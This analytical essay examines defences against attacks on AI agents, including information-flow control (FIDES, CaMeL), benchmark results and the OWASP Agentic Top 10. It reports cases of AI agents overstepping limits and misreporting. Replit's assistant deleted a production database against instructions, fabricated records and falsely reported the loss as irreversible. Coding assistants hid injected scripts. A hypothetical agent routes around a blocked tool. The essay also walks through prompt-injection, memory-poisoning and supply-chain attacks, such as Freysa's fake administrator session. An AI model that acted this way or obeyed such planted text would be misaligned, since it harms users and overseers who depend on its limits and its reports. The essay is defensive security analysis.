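Microsoft's FIDES uses information-flow control, which attaches labels to data and carries them along as the data moves. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data one label for integrity (trusted or untrusted) and another for confidentiality (who may read it). When a result *z* depends on *x* and *y*, its label combines theirs:

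label(*z*) = label(*x*) ⊔ label(*y*)

The symbol ⊔ combines two labels into the least restrictive label that is at least as restrictive as both. Anything made partly from untrusted data is untrusted. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dev may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a summary of both.

Ordinary software compares the labels with a policy before each tool call. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a later Microsoft paper, sets out the two policies that matter most. The first allows an action if the agent decided on it before any untrusted text entered its context. The second allows the agent to send data if every recipient is permitted to read it. A tool call that sends data needs to satisfy only one of them. Emailing the price list fails both, because the agent decided to send it after reading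 a stranger's email and the recipient isn't permitted to read it. Neither check depends on recognising the stranger's email as an attack.

### How well they work

AgentDojo is a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data an agent reads. FIDES stopped every attack in the benchmark when it had suitable policies. When the policy checks were off, every design that Costa and colleagues tested, including FIDES, let practical attacks through, so hiding untrusted text from the model wasn't enough without the policy check before each call.

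Peters-Gill and colleagues extended AgentDojo to teams of agents and found a gap in CaMeL's guarantee. In their demonstration, all three agents were running CaMeL, and someone had planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The agent that queried the database ignored the instruction, as did the agent in charge. But the agent in charge pasted a summary of the results into its request to the third agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

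The fix was to send trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. This supports the view that most attacks share one cause, because OWASP gives Insecure Inter-Agent Communication its own entry, yet this example of it needed only an existing fix applied in one more place. In the benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0.0% with the separate channels. CaMeL on each agent therefore accounted for most of the improvement, and the separate channels stopped the few attacks that remained.

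Two other recent tests are less favourable. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that attacks from an existing benchmark all failed against a recent model, even without a defence, so it uses newly generated attacks. CaMeL cut the success rate of these from 17.5% to 2.5%, but the agent completed only 27.5% of its tasks. PromptArmor, which doesn't isolate the agent in this way, let through 7.5% of attacks and kept task completion at 90%. These percentages would all fit a set of 40 cases, in which the two defences would differ by two successful attacks. That is too few to rank them on security, but the gap in task completion is large.

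*INFUSE* (2026) tested a CaMeL-style control on agents that run shell commands and found that attack success stayed about the same. The control kept CaMeL's policy check on commands but omitted the rest of the system, including the quarantined model, and the team limits its conclusion to that adaptation. The result suggests that companies that adopt only part of such a design may get little protection from it.

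| Defence | Test | Attack success, undefended | Attack success, defended | Effect on usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES (Costa and colleagues) | AgentDojo | Practical attacks succeed | 0% | The extra machinery alone costs 6.3% |
| PRUDENTIA, built on FIDES (Kolluri and colleagues) | WASP, a web-browsing benchmark | 14.6% to 61.1% | 0% | As many tasks completed, or more |
| CaMeL on each agent (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | AgentDojo extended to teams | 12.9% | 0.2% | Not compared here |
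| CaMeL with separate channels (Peters-Gill and colleagues) | AgentDojo extended to teams | 12.9% | 0.0% | A loss that tends to shrink with stronger models |
| CaMeL (*The Devil is in the Context*) | Newly generated cases | 17.5% | 2.5% | 27.5% of tasks completed |
| Policy check in CaMeL's style (*INFUSE*) | Shell commands | Not compared here | About unchanged | A small loss |

### Why the cost varies so much

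The size of the drawback depends mainly on whether the agent has to read outside text to decide what to do next. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if the same sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data contains.

"Send today's schedule to my boss" is data-independent because the agent reads the calendar and sends an email whatever the calendar contains. But when a user says "Do the tasks on my to-do list", the list legitimately determines what the agent does, so a rule that prevents outside text from determining the agent's actions would block the task.

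This explains why PRUDENTIA, the agent that Kolluri and colleagues built on FIDES, did so well on WASP. The benchmark's ordinary tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, and neither requires the agent to act on what strangers wrote. PRUDENTIA could therefore hide all user-written content from the planning model, which also removed a distraction. It completed more tasks than the undefended agent in seven of eight combinations of model and website, and the same number in the eighth.

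On AgentDojo, which has more tasks that depend on the data, earlier systems of this kind lost up to 30% in task completion. Kolluri and colleagues think that comparison is unfair, because it compares an agent working entirely alone with one that a person may help without limit. Companies already make agents ask permission before risky actions. With OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that had to ask before every consequential action finished 24.3% of tasks without human help. FIDES finished 50.1% and PRUDENTIA 59.1%, because they asked only when an action would break a policy.

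A person still has to answer the remaining requests. Kolluri and colleagues let the user endorse a whole email as trustworthy, so that an agent working through ten tasks in it needs one approval instead of ten. But the user might endorse text she can't see, such as a paragraph in white on a white background. The team's zero attack rate on AgentDojo depends on the assumption that people catch malicious actions when asked, and evidence from Anthropic suggests that they often don't. Willison describes a study in which the company slipped one clearly dangerous command into the permission requests of 1,053 paid testers, and only 13.6% refused it.

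Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so they recommend agents with narrower jobs. Their ten case studies include a customer service chatbot that can only choose from a menu and a CV screener that reads each application separately. Following this advice would probably mean splitting the sales assistant into several smaller tools, which might remove much of its appeal.

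### False facts instead of orders

So far the attacks have mostly been orders, such as "find this file and send it here". An attacker can also leave the agent's task unchanged and give it false information. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) built 90 test cases of this kind in *Beyond Instruction Override*. In one, a company asks its agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and to take the refund from the order record, which allows $899.99. The buyer submits evidence that falsely lists the authorised refund as $1,074.99. An agent that believes the buyer still does its assigned task with the right tool, but pays the wrong amount.

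Each case had up to six kinds of attack, all aimed at the same harmful result. Some told the agent what to do, while others misstated a rule, the options available, the consequences of an action, the meaning of a number, or the current state of affairs. Across five models, attacks succeeded 17.0% of the time without a defence. Restricting which tools the agent could call only lowered this to 15.4%, because the agent was calling the right tools. A filter that finds and removes injected text cut the success rate of direct orders to 2.4%, but false claims about the current state of affairs still worked 12.1% of the time.

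These results count against the version of the single-cause argument in which the cause is a missing boundary between instructions and data. A model that never mistook data for an instruction could still read the buyer's claim as data, accept it as true, and overpay.

Zhang and colleagues propose a different boundary, counting outside content as an injection when it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no authority to make. The buyer may say why she wants a refund, but she has no authority over the amount. Their definition is close to Hardy's diagnosis, since the agent fails to connect a decision with the person entitled to make it. It also attributes more attacks to a single cause than the instruction-and-data version does.

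CaMeL can enforce part of this rule. In the same experiments, Zhang and colleagues set it to accept amounts and recipients only from trusted fields, but they had to write policies for every action and label the fields in each tool's results. A company would have to do the same for its own systems. Free text is even harder to protect, because a policy that controls who receives an email usually can't check whether its contents are true.

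### What the designs leave out

All of these defences depend on someone deciding correctly which sources to trust. Kolluri and colleagues assume that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, and they explicitly exclude attacks by the user, malicious text in tool descriptions, and errors the model makes on its own. A poisoned tool description fits the single-cause view, since it is still text that the model shouldn't have obeyed. But FIDES would let it through because the developer has labelled it as trusted. Preventing this attack requires checking where the tool came from, which is separate from tracking data while the agent runs.

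Errors that occur without an attacker fit the single-cause explanation less well. Limiting the agent's permissions would make many of them less harmful, but tracking the origin of text wouldn't help when all the text came from the right people. The benchmarks group attacks by task or technique rather than by OWASP entry, so they can't show what share of a list one design would cover; that would take an entry-by-entry comparison.

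Better models may reduce the problem at its source. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most users of Claude Code, its programming agent. The mode lets the agent work without asking for approval at each step, and blocks actions it classifies as dangerous. According to Willison, a company that Anthropic hired tested 72 injection scenarios, and none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in this mode.

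This is strong evidence of progress, but less strong than 720 independent attempts would be, because the attempts came from only 72 scenarios. If those were a random sample of possible attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 4%, and attackers don't choose at random. Willison wants independent tests, and doubts that any such mode could stop a malicious software package whose installation looks like an ordinary step. He says the result has made him keener to keep agents away from data and tools that could do harm.

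### One cause, several places to intervene

Attacks can share a real cause that is too general to show engineers what to fix. David C points out that SQL injection, malicious scripts in web pages and buffer overflows (in which input spills into memory it shouldn't reach) all involve confusion between data and instructions. Engineers solved them separately, using parameterised queries for databases and, in some processors, a feature that tags memory by purpose. Knowing the common cause didn't supply either design. The diagnosis "the agent has too much authority" is also too general until someone works out what authority each task needs. The rule "outside text must not choose the agent's actions" is more useful because an engineer can build and test it.

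People may also need separate names for reasons unrelated to the fix. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They treat Willison's combination as the condition that makes several listed threats exploitable, including prompt injection and goal hijacking, and they admit that many of their categories overlap. They keep the categories separate because similar attacks can fall under different policies. A company that loses money after an attack needs to know whether to claim on its cyber or crime insurance, which the root cause doesn't determine.

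The most developed objection comes from a paper that finds the single label itself misleading. Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, argue that "prompt injection" has become a catch-all that hides how attacks unfold. They divide attacks into seven stages, borrowing the idea of a kill chain from the analysis of conventional malware:

- **Initial access:** the attacker's text enters the model's context.
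- **Privilege escalation:** the text gets the model to do something it was trained or told to refuse.
- **Reconnaissance:** the model reveals which files, tools and other agents are within reach.
- **Persistence:** the text survives in memory or stored documents.
- **Command and control:** the agent keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker.
- **Lateral movement:** the attack spreads to other agents, users or programs.
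- **Actions on objective:** the attacker gets the result, such as stolen data or money.

They applied the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026 and found at least 21 with four or more stages. None of the three cases from 2023 had that many, compared with seven of twelve from 2024 and fifteen of twenty-one from 2025 and early 2026. The trend is suggestive, but they chose prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers looking for new things an attack could do. Products also gained memory and more tools over the same period, which gave attacks more stages to pass through.

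The paper's own table gives one root cause for prompt injection, the lack of separation between instructions and user input, so the disagreement is over what follows from that cause. Brodt and colleagues assume that some attacks will get in, so they want defences at every later stage, and they find those defences unevenly developed. They list many measures against initial access and privilege escalation, three against lateral movement, and none against reconnaissance.

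Other classifications suggest that the stages of an attack, which show where a defender could still interrupt it, are distinct from the cause that made it possible. *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection* (2026) calls the kill chain "an operational view, not a second anatomy", and notes that attacks can skip stages or take them in another order. *SoK* (2026) excludes reconnaissance and command and control from PIAtlas, its scheme for sorting injection techniques, because they belong to an attack's life cycle.

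Persistent attacks are one reason a defender needs both. If the sales assistant had run CaMeL from its first day, the hidden paragraph would probably never have controlled what the assistant saved to memory. But a company that installs CaMeL after an attack still has to find and delete whatever the attacker stored in memory, or treat the whole memory as untrusted.

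## Do the ten agent categories name different mechanisms?

Only some of the ten categories name different mechanisms. If language models could separate instructions from data perfectly, Agent Goal Hijack would mostly disappear from OWASP's Agentic Top 10, but four entries would stay much as they are: supply chain vulnerabilities, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, and exploitation of human trust. The other five (tool misuse, identity abuse, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, and rogue agents) would each lose only some of their cases.

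### Two questions for every entry

The test consists of two questions about each entry. The first is whether the problem would remain if the model separated instructions from data perfectly. Such a model would never follow an instruction from an unauthorized sender, however the instruction was worded or hidden. It would still accept false information, make mistakes, and obey a thief who had stolen a real user's password.

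Second, would the problem remain if the agent had only the access its current task needs? If the saleswoman asked her assistant to summarise the morning's email, it would get read access to the inbox and nothing else. This question is only about access. OWASP's list also introduces a broader idea, "least agency", which the security company Aikido explains as granting agents the minimum autonomy required for safe, bounded tasks. An agent with little access can still use it too freely, for example by sending fifty emails without checking with anyone.

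The definitions below come from Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI*, which summarizes each OWASP entry in one line. Many of the cases come from *ASI Agentic Exploits & Incidents*, a tracker in which OWASP volunteers assign the list's codes to known incidents. Some of its rows are only proposed additions.

### Goal hijack and tool misuse

**ASI01, Agent Goal Hijack**, means redirecting an agent's goals or plans through injected instructions or poisoned content. OWASP's example is EchoLeak, in which a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot leak confidential data. The attacker's text enters the context window, the model treats it as an instruction, and the agent starts work on the attacker's task. The harm comes later, when the agent uses a tool.

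A model that perfectly separated instructions from data would read the order and carry on with the user's request. The "poisoned content" part of the definition would still partly apply, because false information can change an agent's plan even when it contains no instructions. Reducing the agent's access wouldn't prevent a hijack, but it would limit what a hijacked agent could do.

**ASI02, Tool Misuse and Exploitation**, means misusing legitimate tools through unsafe chaining, ambiguous instructions or manipulated tool outputs. The launch article by Sotiropoulos and colleagues cites Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant, without describing what happened. The definition already contains three different chains of events:

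- Manipulated tool output reaches the model as outside text, so this is often prompt injection by another route.
- An ambiguous instruction comes from the user, who has every right to give it.
- In unsafe chaining, several permitted steps add up to something forbidden, such as reading a database, exporting it to a spreadsheet and emailing the spreadsheet to an outsider.

The spreadsheet example appears in a draft of the entry by M and Goodman, *Update ASI02_Tool_Misuse_and_Exploitation .md*, and the review comments show how much trouble the category boundaries caused. A reviewer thought the example belonged under ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse, and the discussion ended in agreement to remove it. Yet unsafe chaining is still in Microsoft's summary of the finished entry. The reviewer also asked whether the draft's first example, an email summariser that can delete and send messages, was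 just a classic permissions problem. The reply was that it was "ABSOLUTELY a permissions problem", listed first because it was one of the biggest issues with tools. The reviewer also wrote "ASI03" beside the draft's first recommended fix, least privilege.

M and Goodman's discussion produced a rule for one hard case, where agent A gets agent B to do something harmful. If A pretended to be someone else, the case is an identity problem. If A only persuaded B to do something B was already allowed to do, it is tool misuse. If A did both, and the pretence made the misuse possible, identity is the primary cause. Two people could apply this rule to the same incident and get the same answer.

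But the rule doesn't match how others read the list. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a guide from a security vendor, describes the confused deputy as a common pattern of identity abuse, in which an agent with few privileges relays valid-looking instructions to one with many. This involves no impersonation, so the draft's rule would classify it as tool misuse. If two companies compared their ASI02 and ASI03 totals, the totals could differ only because the companies classified the same kind of event differently.

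The reviewer also raises a case that matters for the test, in which an agent picks up a wrong figure, with no attacker involved, and uses the right tool to write it into the company's accounts. Perfect separation wouldn't help, because nobody gave a false order. Tighter access wouldn't help either if editing the accounts is the agent's job.

### Identity and the supply chain

**ASI03, Identity and Privilege Abuse**, means exploiting delegated trust, inherited credentials or chains of roles to gain unauthorised access. Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention leaked credentials but name no incident. Adversa AI's *OWASP ASI03* describes one from August 2025. Attackers stole access tokens (digital keys that let one program into another) from Drift, a chatbot integration owned by Salesloft, and used them to reach more than 700 organisations in ten days.

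The attacker only had to steal a token and present it to a customer's system to gain access. This did not require fooling a model, so a better model would have made no difference. Narrower tokens would have limited the attacker's access, but a thief can still use any token that works for the chatbot.

Least privilege would prevent other cases under the same entry. PointGuard AI describes a manager agent that hands its full access to a worker with a narrow job, and an agent that stores credentials which a later session misuses. The company also says that ASI03 often follows from prompt injection, which perfect separation would stop. So the entry includes a theft that neither remedy fully prevents, an inheritance problem that least privilege prevents, and a deception that perfect separation prevents.

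**ASI04, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities**, covers compromised or tampered third-party agents, tools, plugins, registries and update channels. The launch article's example, the exploit of GitHub's connector, fits this category poorly because the attacker planted text in an issue rather than tampering with the connector. *ASI Agentic Exploits & Incidents* assigns five codes to what appears to be the same exploit, and ASI04 is not one of them.

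Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* describes a case that fits the definition much better. LiteLLM is a software package that connects dozens of agent frameworks to language models. In March 2026 an autonomous attack bot, hackerbot-claw, obtained the token that LiteLLM's developers used to publish new versions, through a compromised automation setup at another company, Aqua Security. The bot then published two versions of LiteLLM with a backdoor, which were downloaded nearly 47,000 times in the three hours they were available.

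The backdoor was ordinary code, so it could work whether or not a model read anything. Least privilege would have helped only a little, since a gateway between agents and models has to handle the traffic between them. Help Net Security also reports that the publisher of a malicious tool, postmark-mcp, released fifteen clean versions before adding one line that stole data, so a company that inspected an earlier version would have found nothing wrong.

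Some supply chain attacks do use text, and these are harder to classify. SC Media describes how researchers at Pillar Security hid instructions in rules files, which developers share to steer coding assistants. GitHub Copilot and Cursor followed the instructions, added an outside script to the files they generated, and didn't mention it in their replies. Even a model that perfectly separated instructions from data might follow them, because a rules file is meant to contain instructions and the developer had given it that authority without seeing the hidden text.

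### Code and memory

**ASI05, Unexpected Code Execution**, means using code that an agent writes or runs to cause unintended execution, a compromise, or an escape from the environment that should contain it. The launch article cites a case involving AutoGPT, an open-source agent, but again gives no details.

Two flaws in coding tools show how such attacks work. Cursor let its agent run certain commands without asking, including harmless ones such as "git branch", which lists versions of a project. Help Net Security explains that an attacker could alter the agent's working environment so that these approved commands delivered the attacker's code. The list of approved commands made the attack easier because it included the ones the attacker needed. In OpenAI's Codex, the agent's output could change the boundary of its sandbox, the restricted area in which it runs code. In both products, the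 security controls depended partly on something the attacker or the agent could influence.

The tracker's example is a much older kind of flaw, a familiar web vulnerability in a program that happens to run agents. Flowise, a framework for building agents, let anyone upload any file without logging in, which attackers could potentially use to control the server. Perfect separation would not prevent this, though it would stop a planted email from getting an agent to run a command. Least privilege also helps only in some cases. A customer-service agent can have its ability to run code removed, but a coding agent needs that ability to do its job.

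**ASI06, Memory and Context Poisoning**, means corrupting stored context to bias an agent's later reasoning and actions. Sotiropoulos and colleagues cite an attack on the memory of Google's Gemini that changed its behaviour long after the first interaction. A proposed addition to *ASI Agentic Exploits & Incidents* describes another attack in more detail. Researchers at Princeton and the Sentient Foundation studied ElizaOS, a framework for agents that handle cryptocurrency, whose agents shared one memory across platforms such as Discord and X. An attacker could plant an instruction on one platform. When a legitimate user then made a request on another, the agent retrieved the instruction and could transfer money without authorisation.

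The steps are the same as in a goal hijack, except for the delay and the change of user. Perfect separation would make the stored order harmless, but it would not help with a stored false fact, such as a note that a supplier has changed its bank account. Giving each platform its own memory would have blocked the ElizaOS attack, since serving a user on X doesn't require notes from strangers on Discord. But a sales assistant that is useful because it remembers suppliers must write notes about them, some of which will come from the suppliers' emails.

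### Messages between agents, and failures that spread

**ASI07, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication**, means spoofing, intercepting or manipulating messages between agents because authentication or integrity checks are weak. The launch article names no incident. The tracker lists one from April 2025 in which a malicious agent falsely described itself as highly trustworthy in an open directory. A model that chose the best agent for a task picked it, and it could then intercept sensitive data and pass it on.

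That attack didn't need an instruction, because the model choosing the agent treated its description as information and relied on it. Checking who had vouched for the agent would have helped, but separating instructions from data would not have. Even perfect separation depends on knowing who sent each message, so it fails when an attacker forges the sender. Least privilege would reduce what a false agent could intercept, although agents that work together still have to share some information.

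The leak between CaMeL agents fits the title of ASI07 but not its definition, because the message did come from the agent in charge and nobody altered it on the way.

**ASI08, Cascading Failures**, describes a single fault that spreads across agents, tools and workflows until it affects the whole system. It also has no named incident in the launch article. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI08* lists several common patterns. In one, a planning agent invents an unsafe step and a second agent runs it automatically. In another, an orchestrating agent pushes a tainted software release to every connected agent. The first begins with a model's mistake and the second with tampering, so ASI08 is defined by how far a fault spreads rather than by what caused it.

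An attacker isn't necessary. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body, puts "compounding errors across a multi-step workflow" beside prompt injection as a way for agents to end up acting outside their intended scope. The arithmetic is unforgiving. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one error in a 50-step task is

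1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 0.39

Tighter access removes some routes by which an error could spread, but it can't remove the ones the agent needs for its work. Checkpoints between steps would do more to contain errors, and they limit the agent's autonomy rather than its access.

### Human trust and rogue agents

**ASI09, Human-Agent Trust Exploitation**, means abusing people's trust in an agent to get unsafe approvals or extract sensitive information. Sotiropoulos and colleagues describe operators approving harmful actions after reading confident, polished explanations, but they don't name a case. The mechanism is a person believing an agent's persuasive but wrong account and authorising the harm. That account can come from a hijacked model or from one that has made a mistake. Restricting the agent's access doesn't solve the problem, because the person can use their own access on the agent's behalf.

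A proposed row in the tracker shows how easily cases can be misfiled under this entry. Freysa was an agent in a game, with a treasury of cryptocurrency and one rule, never to approve outgoing transfers. Players paid for each attempt to talk it out of the rule. After 481 failures, a player presented the conversation as a new administrator session and convinced the agent that its transfer tool was for incoming money. The player then offered a $100 donation, and the agent sent out about $47,000. The proposal files this under ASI01 and ASI09, but ASI09 covers attacks that exploit a person's trust in an agent, and here a person exploited the agent's trust in him.

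Freysa is also a fairly clear case for the second question. An agent that must never send money doesn't need a tool for sending it, although the game required one.

**ASI10, Rogue Agents**, covers agents that cause harm beyond their intended scope because they have drifted or been compromised. OWASP's example is a coding agent at Replit that deleted a database with no attacker involved. Its tracker also uses ASI10 for the attacker-built false agent in the open directory. The entry therefore includes agents that go wrong by themselves, agents that an attacker has taken over, and agents that were hostile from the start. Perfect separation would help only with the second kind, at least where the takeover came through planted text.

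### The answers side by side

The answers in the table are based on each entry's definition, not on every case that OWASP has filed under it. "Yes" means that the problem would largely remain, even if it did less damage. "Depends" means that some cases would stop and others would continue.

| Entry | What it names | Would it remain with perfect separation? | Would it remain with only the access the task needs? |
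|---|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Entry point | Mostly no: planted orders would fail, but false facts could still change a plan | Yes: a hijack could still happen, with less within reach |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse | Consequence | **Depends:** planted text would fail; vague requests and wrong figures would still cause misuse | **Depends:** spare tools would be gone; the agent could still misuse one it needs |
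| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | Missing control | **Depends:** relayed orders would fail; stolen tokens would still work | **Depends:** inherited access would be gone; a thief could use what was left |
| ASI04 Supply Chain | Entry point | Yes: tampered code runs without the model reading it | Yes: a tampered component can abuse the access its job requires |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | Consequence | **Depends:** planted commands would fail; flaws in the surrounding software would remain | **Depends:** many agents can lose the ability to run code; coding agents can't |
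| ASI06 Memory Poisoning | Persistence method | **Depends:** stored orders would fail; stored falsehoods would still mislead | **Depends:** separate memories would stop attacks across users, but not within one user's notes |
| ASI07 Inter-Agent Communication | Missing control | Yes: a forged message seems to come from someone with authority | Yes: agents that cooperate must still exchange messages |
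| ASI08 Cascading Failures | Consequence | Yes: an honest mistake can spread too | Yes: a fault can follow the connections the work requires |
| ASI09 Human Trust | Cause | Yes: people can believe a wrong answer whatever produced it | Yes: a person can approve the action with her own authority |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | Cause or consequence | **Depends:** takeovers through text would fail; agents could still go wrong unprompted | **Depends:** a read-only agent can't delete data, but it can give a false report |

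Some of the labels in the second column are arguable. Goal hijack can be seen as an entry point in the attacker's progress or as a consequence of the email that caused it. ASI09 could equally be a missing control, since a second reviewer might have caught the bad approval. The labels for the same five entries depend on the case in both columns, which is a more useful result. Each of those five names covers several chains of events, so a team that knows only the ASI code can't tell which remedy it needs.

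Perfect separation would nearly eliminate one entry. Least privilege eliminates none, but it reduces the damage from nearly all of them, including most of those unrelated to injected text. An engineer who could have only one might reasonably choose least privilege, both for its wider effect and because perfect separation doesn't exist.

Vendors' mappings suggest similar overlaps. Microsoft says one feature of Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, reduces ASI02, ASI04 and ASI05. Developers build agents from predefined actions and connectors, which limits what the agents can call. Microsoft also lists the ability to disable or restrict an agent as a control for both ASI07 and ASI08. Vendors have a reason to claim as many entries per feature as possible, and the second claim looks weak because switching an agent off may contain the damage from a forged message but doesn't help the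 next agent recognise one. For ASI09, Microsoft offers controls against data leaks, which address the half of the definition about extracting information but not the half about unsafe approvals.

### One attack, seven codes

Several entries can be successive stages of a single attack. Suppose the sales assistant now keeps notes between sessions and can send requests to the company's finance agent:

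1. Hidden text in a supplier's email gives the assistant a new task (ASI01).
2. The assistant saves that task as a note, so it is still there the following week (ASI06).
3. While arranging a meeting, the assistant finds the note and opens the price files with the saleswoman's full access, though scheduling needs only her calendar (ASI03).
4. It sends the price list to the attacker with the ordinary mail tool (ASI02).
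5. It asks the finance agent for a new set of discounts, and the finance agent doesn't check who authorised them (ASI07).
6. The saleswoman sees a tidy summary of the discounts and approves it (ASI09).
7. Billing agents apply the discounts to hundreds of invoices (ASI08).

The remaining entries also fit with small changes. The attacker could have started with a tampered plugin (ASI04) or used a command line instead of the mail tool (ASI05). Someone reading the logs afterwards might call the assistant a rogue agent (ASI10). Perfect separation would break this chain at the first step, and per-task access would break it at the third. Checking the messages between agents would break it only at the fifth, after the price list has leaked.

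The later entries are still useful, because a check at the fifth step could catch an attack that the defender missed at the first. But they are poor units for counting incidents, since a company that suffered this attack once could report either one incident or seven and be consistent with the list.

OWASP's volunteers already assign codes generously. Seven of the tracker's incidents from February to June 2025 have 25 codes in total, an average of about 3.6, while Kumar and colleagues assigned about two per record in their registry. A flaw in Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, has the most, with seven. Text on a web page got Operator to follow an attacker's instructions, open pages where the user was logged in, and expose private data. Its codes include supply chain vulnerabilities and insecure communication between agents, although the tracker's description mentions neither a tampered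 component nor a second agent.

Among those seven incidents, ASI01 appears three times, each time with ASI02 and ASI06. Seven incidents is a small sample, and a fuller count might separate the three codes. But if they usually appear together, the second and third add little information to the first. ASI06's title may partly explain the overlap. Any injected text "poisons" the context in a loose sense, so a volunteer who goes by the title will add ASI06 to every injection, but the definition covers only context the agent stores.

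In the Pillar Security research, hidden instructions redirected a coding assistant much as EchoLeak's email redirected Copilot, but the tracker files it under ASI04, ASI08 and ASI09, not ASI01. The reason seems to be that the instructions came from a shared file instead of an email.

M and Goodman's rule for the case with both impersonation and misuse suggests a possible fix, which is to give each incident one primary code for its earliest cause and list the later stages separately. EchoLeak and Operator would then both have ASI01 as their primary code. ASI02 and ASI08 would rarely be primary codes, because they mostly describe what happens after something else has gone wrong. That might be awkward for a top-ten list, but the totals would at least count how many incidents began with each cause.

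### Prompt injection and six of the ten

OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01* maps a single technique, prompt injection, to six of the ten categories, according to Help Net Security, which does not name the six.

Perfect separation would remove most of ASI01 and some cases under ASI02, ASI03, ASI05, ASI06 and ASI10. These are the obvious candidates in the table, and there are also six of them, though the match may be a coincidence. OWASP's tracker suggests that injection reaches more categories, because just three injection cases (EchoLeak, the GitHub issue and Operator) together carry eight of the ten codes. The missing two are ASI05 and ASI10, and injection can plainly lead to ASI05, since an injected order to run a command is about the simplest attack on a coding agent.

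The gap between six and eight probably comes from two senses of "maps to". Injection *can* contribute to threats in almost any of the ten categories, as the sales assistant example shows, but it is *necessary* for very few outside ASI01. A mapping usually records that a technique can contribute, while the single-cause argument needs something closer to necessity. If six categories can involve injection but each also has cases without it, stopping injection would reduce the threats in all six but eliminate perhaps one category.

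Six of the ten categories don't necessarily account for 60% of attacks. Help Net Security says that prompt injection connects most of the recorded incidents, and its headline makes the broader claim that it connects most security failures in production. A count of categories can't support either claim, because one category might contain hundreds of incidents and another only three. The incident the article describes in most detail, the LiteLLM backdoor, involved badly configured automation and a stolen publishing token. To establish the headline's claim, someone would have to check whether each incident would have happened without the injected text.

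### When nobody is attacking

Accidents are the hardest cases for the view that every threat on the list comes from one failure, because they involve no outsider whose text the model could wrongly obey. In 2025, Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database (the live one customers depend on) despite explicit instructions to change nothing. It then fabricated thousands of records and falsely reported that the deletion was irreversible.

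The lack of a boundary between instructions and data doesn't explain this case, because the model didn't follow an instruction from the person authorized to give it.

Excess authority explains it much better. The instruction to change nothing meant that the task needed only read access, but it was just text in the context window, which the model could fail to follow. A read-only setting in the database would have held whatever the model did. Help Net Security reports that OWASP draws the same lesson and notes that the permissions behind this unprovoked failure are the ones an attacker would exploit through prompt injection, so containing the accident and closing the security gap are the same job. OWASP therefore argues that safety and security can't stay in separate teams when agents act autonomously on production data.

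Read-only access would have saved the database, but it wouldn't have stopped the assistant from giving a false report. An engineer who believed the report might have given up on recovering the data. ASI09 describes the same harm, a person misled by a machine's confident output, but here no one was exploiting anything. This harm also needs a different remedy, which is for someone to try the backup instead of asking the agent whether it works.

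The second question in the table also assumes that the agent can't get around its restrictions. Suppose a company blocks the tool its agent normally uses to change the live website, and the agent, trying to finish a task, writes a script that changes the site another way. Such a restriction is closer to advice than to a limit on access. Answering the question for an actual product therefore requires testing what the agent can reach when it tries, because a permissions page won't show this.

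The Agentic Top 10 puts failures like these mainly in ASI10, along with agents that an attacker has taken over. The two require different responses. After a takeover, someone has to find out how the attacker got in, revoke the stolen access and search the agent's memory for anything left behind. At Replit there was no intruder, so searching for one first would have taken time away from recovering the missing database.

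## Why did the first taxonomies of software flaws fail their own test?

The first taxonomies of software flaws failed because one flaw could fit several of their classes, depending on which program the classifier had in mind and how closely they looked. The overlaps in OWASP's agent list are an old problem. Researchers met it in the 1970s while sorting operating system flaws, and Matt Bishop and D. Bailey showed in 1996 that it affected three of the best-known schemes. Their test, that each flaw should fit only one class, was mostly their own, and only one of the three schemes had clearly tried to pass it.

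### Four attempts

The RISOS project at Lawrence Livermore Laboratory studied the security of operating systems for ARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Abbott, Chin and colleagues (1976), in *Security Analysis and Enhancements of Computer Operating Systems*, wrote up the results for managers of government computer centres, who needed to know how much work it would take to make their systems safer. The team had noticed that different manufacturers' machines shared the same mistakes. On several of them, a program that asked for data and then ended before the data arrived would lock up its part of the memory until someone restarted the machine. If mistakes recurred like this, a list of general types would help people look for them in new systems. The team settled on seven:

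| RISOS class | Example |
|---|---|
| Incomplete parameter validation | The system checks the first command in a chain but not the rest |
| Inconsistent parameter validation | One routine accepts a blank space in a name and the others reject it, so nobody can revoke that person's access to a file |
| Implicit sharing of confidential data | The system leaves other people's passwords in memory that a user can read |
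| Asynchronous validation or inadequate serialization | A user changes an address after the system has checked it and before the system uses it |
| Inadequate identification, authorization or authentication | The system runs a user's counterfeit program because it has the same name as a real one |
| Violable prohibition or limit | Users are supposed to stay within their own part of the memory, but nothing enforces this |
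| Exploitable logic error | The system changes someone else's file directory and only then works out that the request was forbidden |

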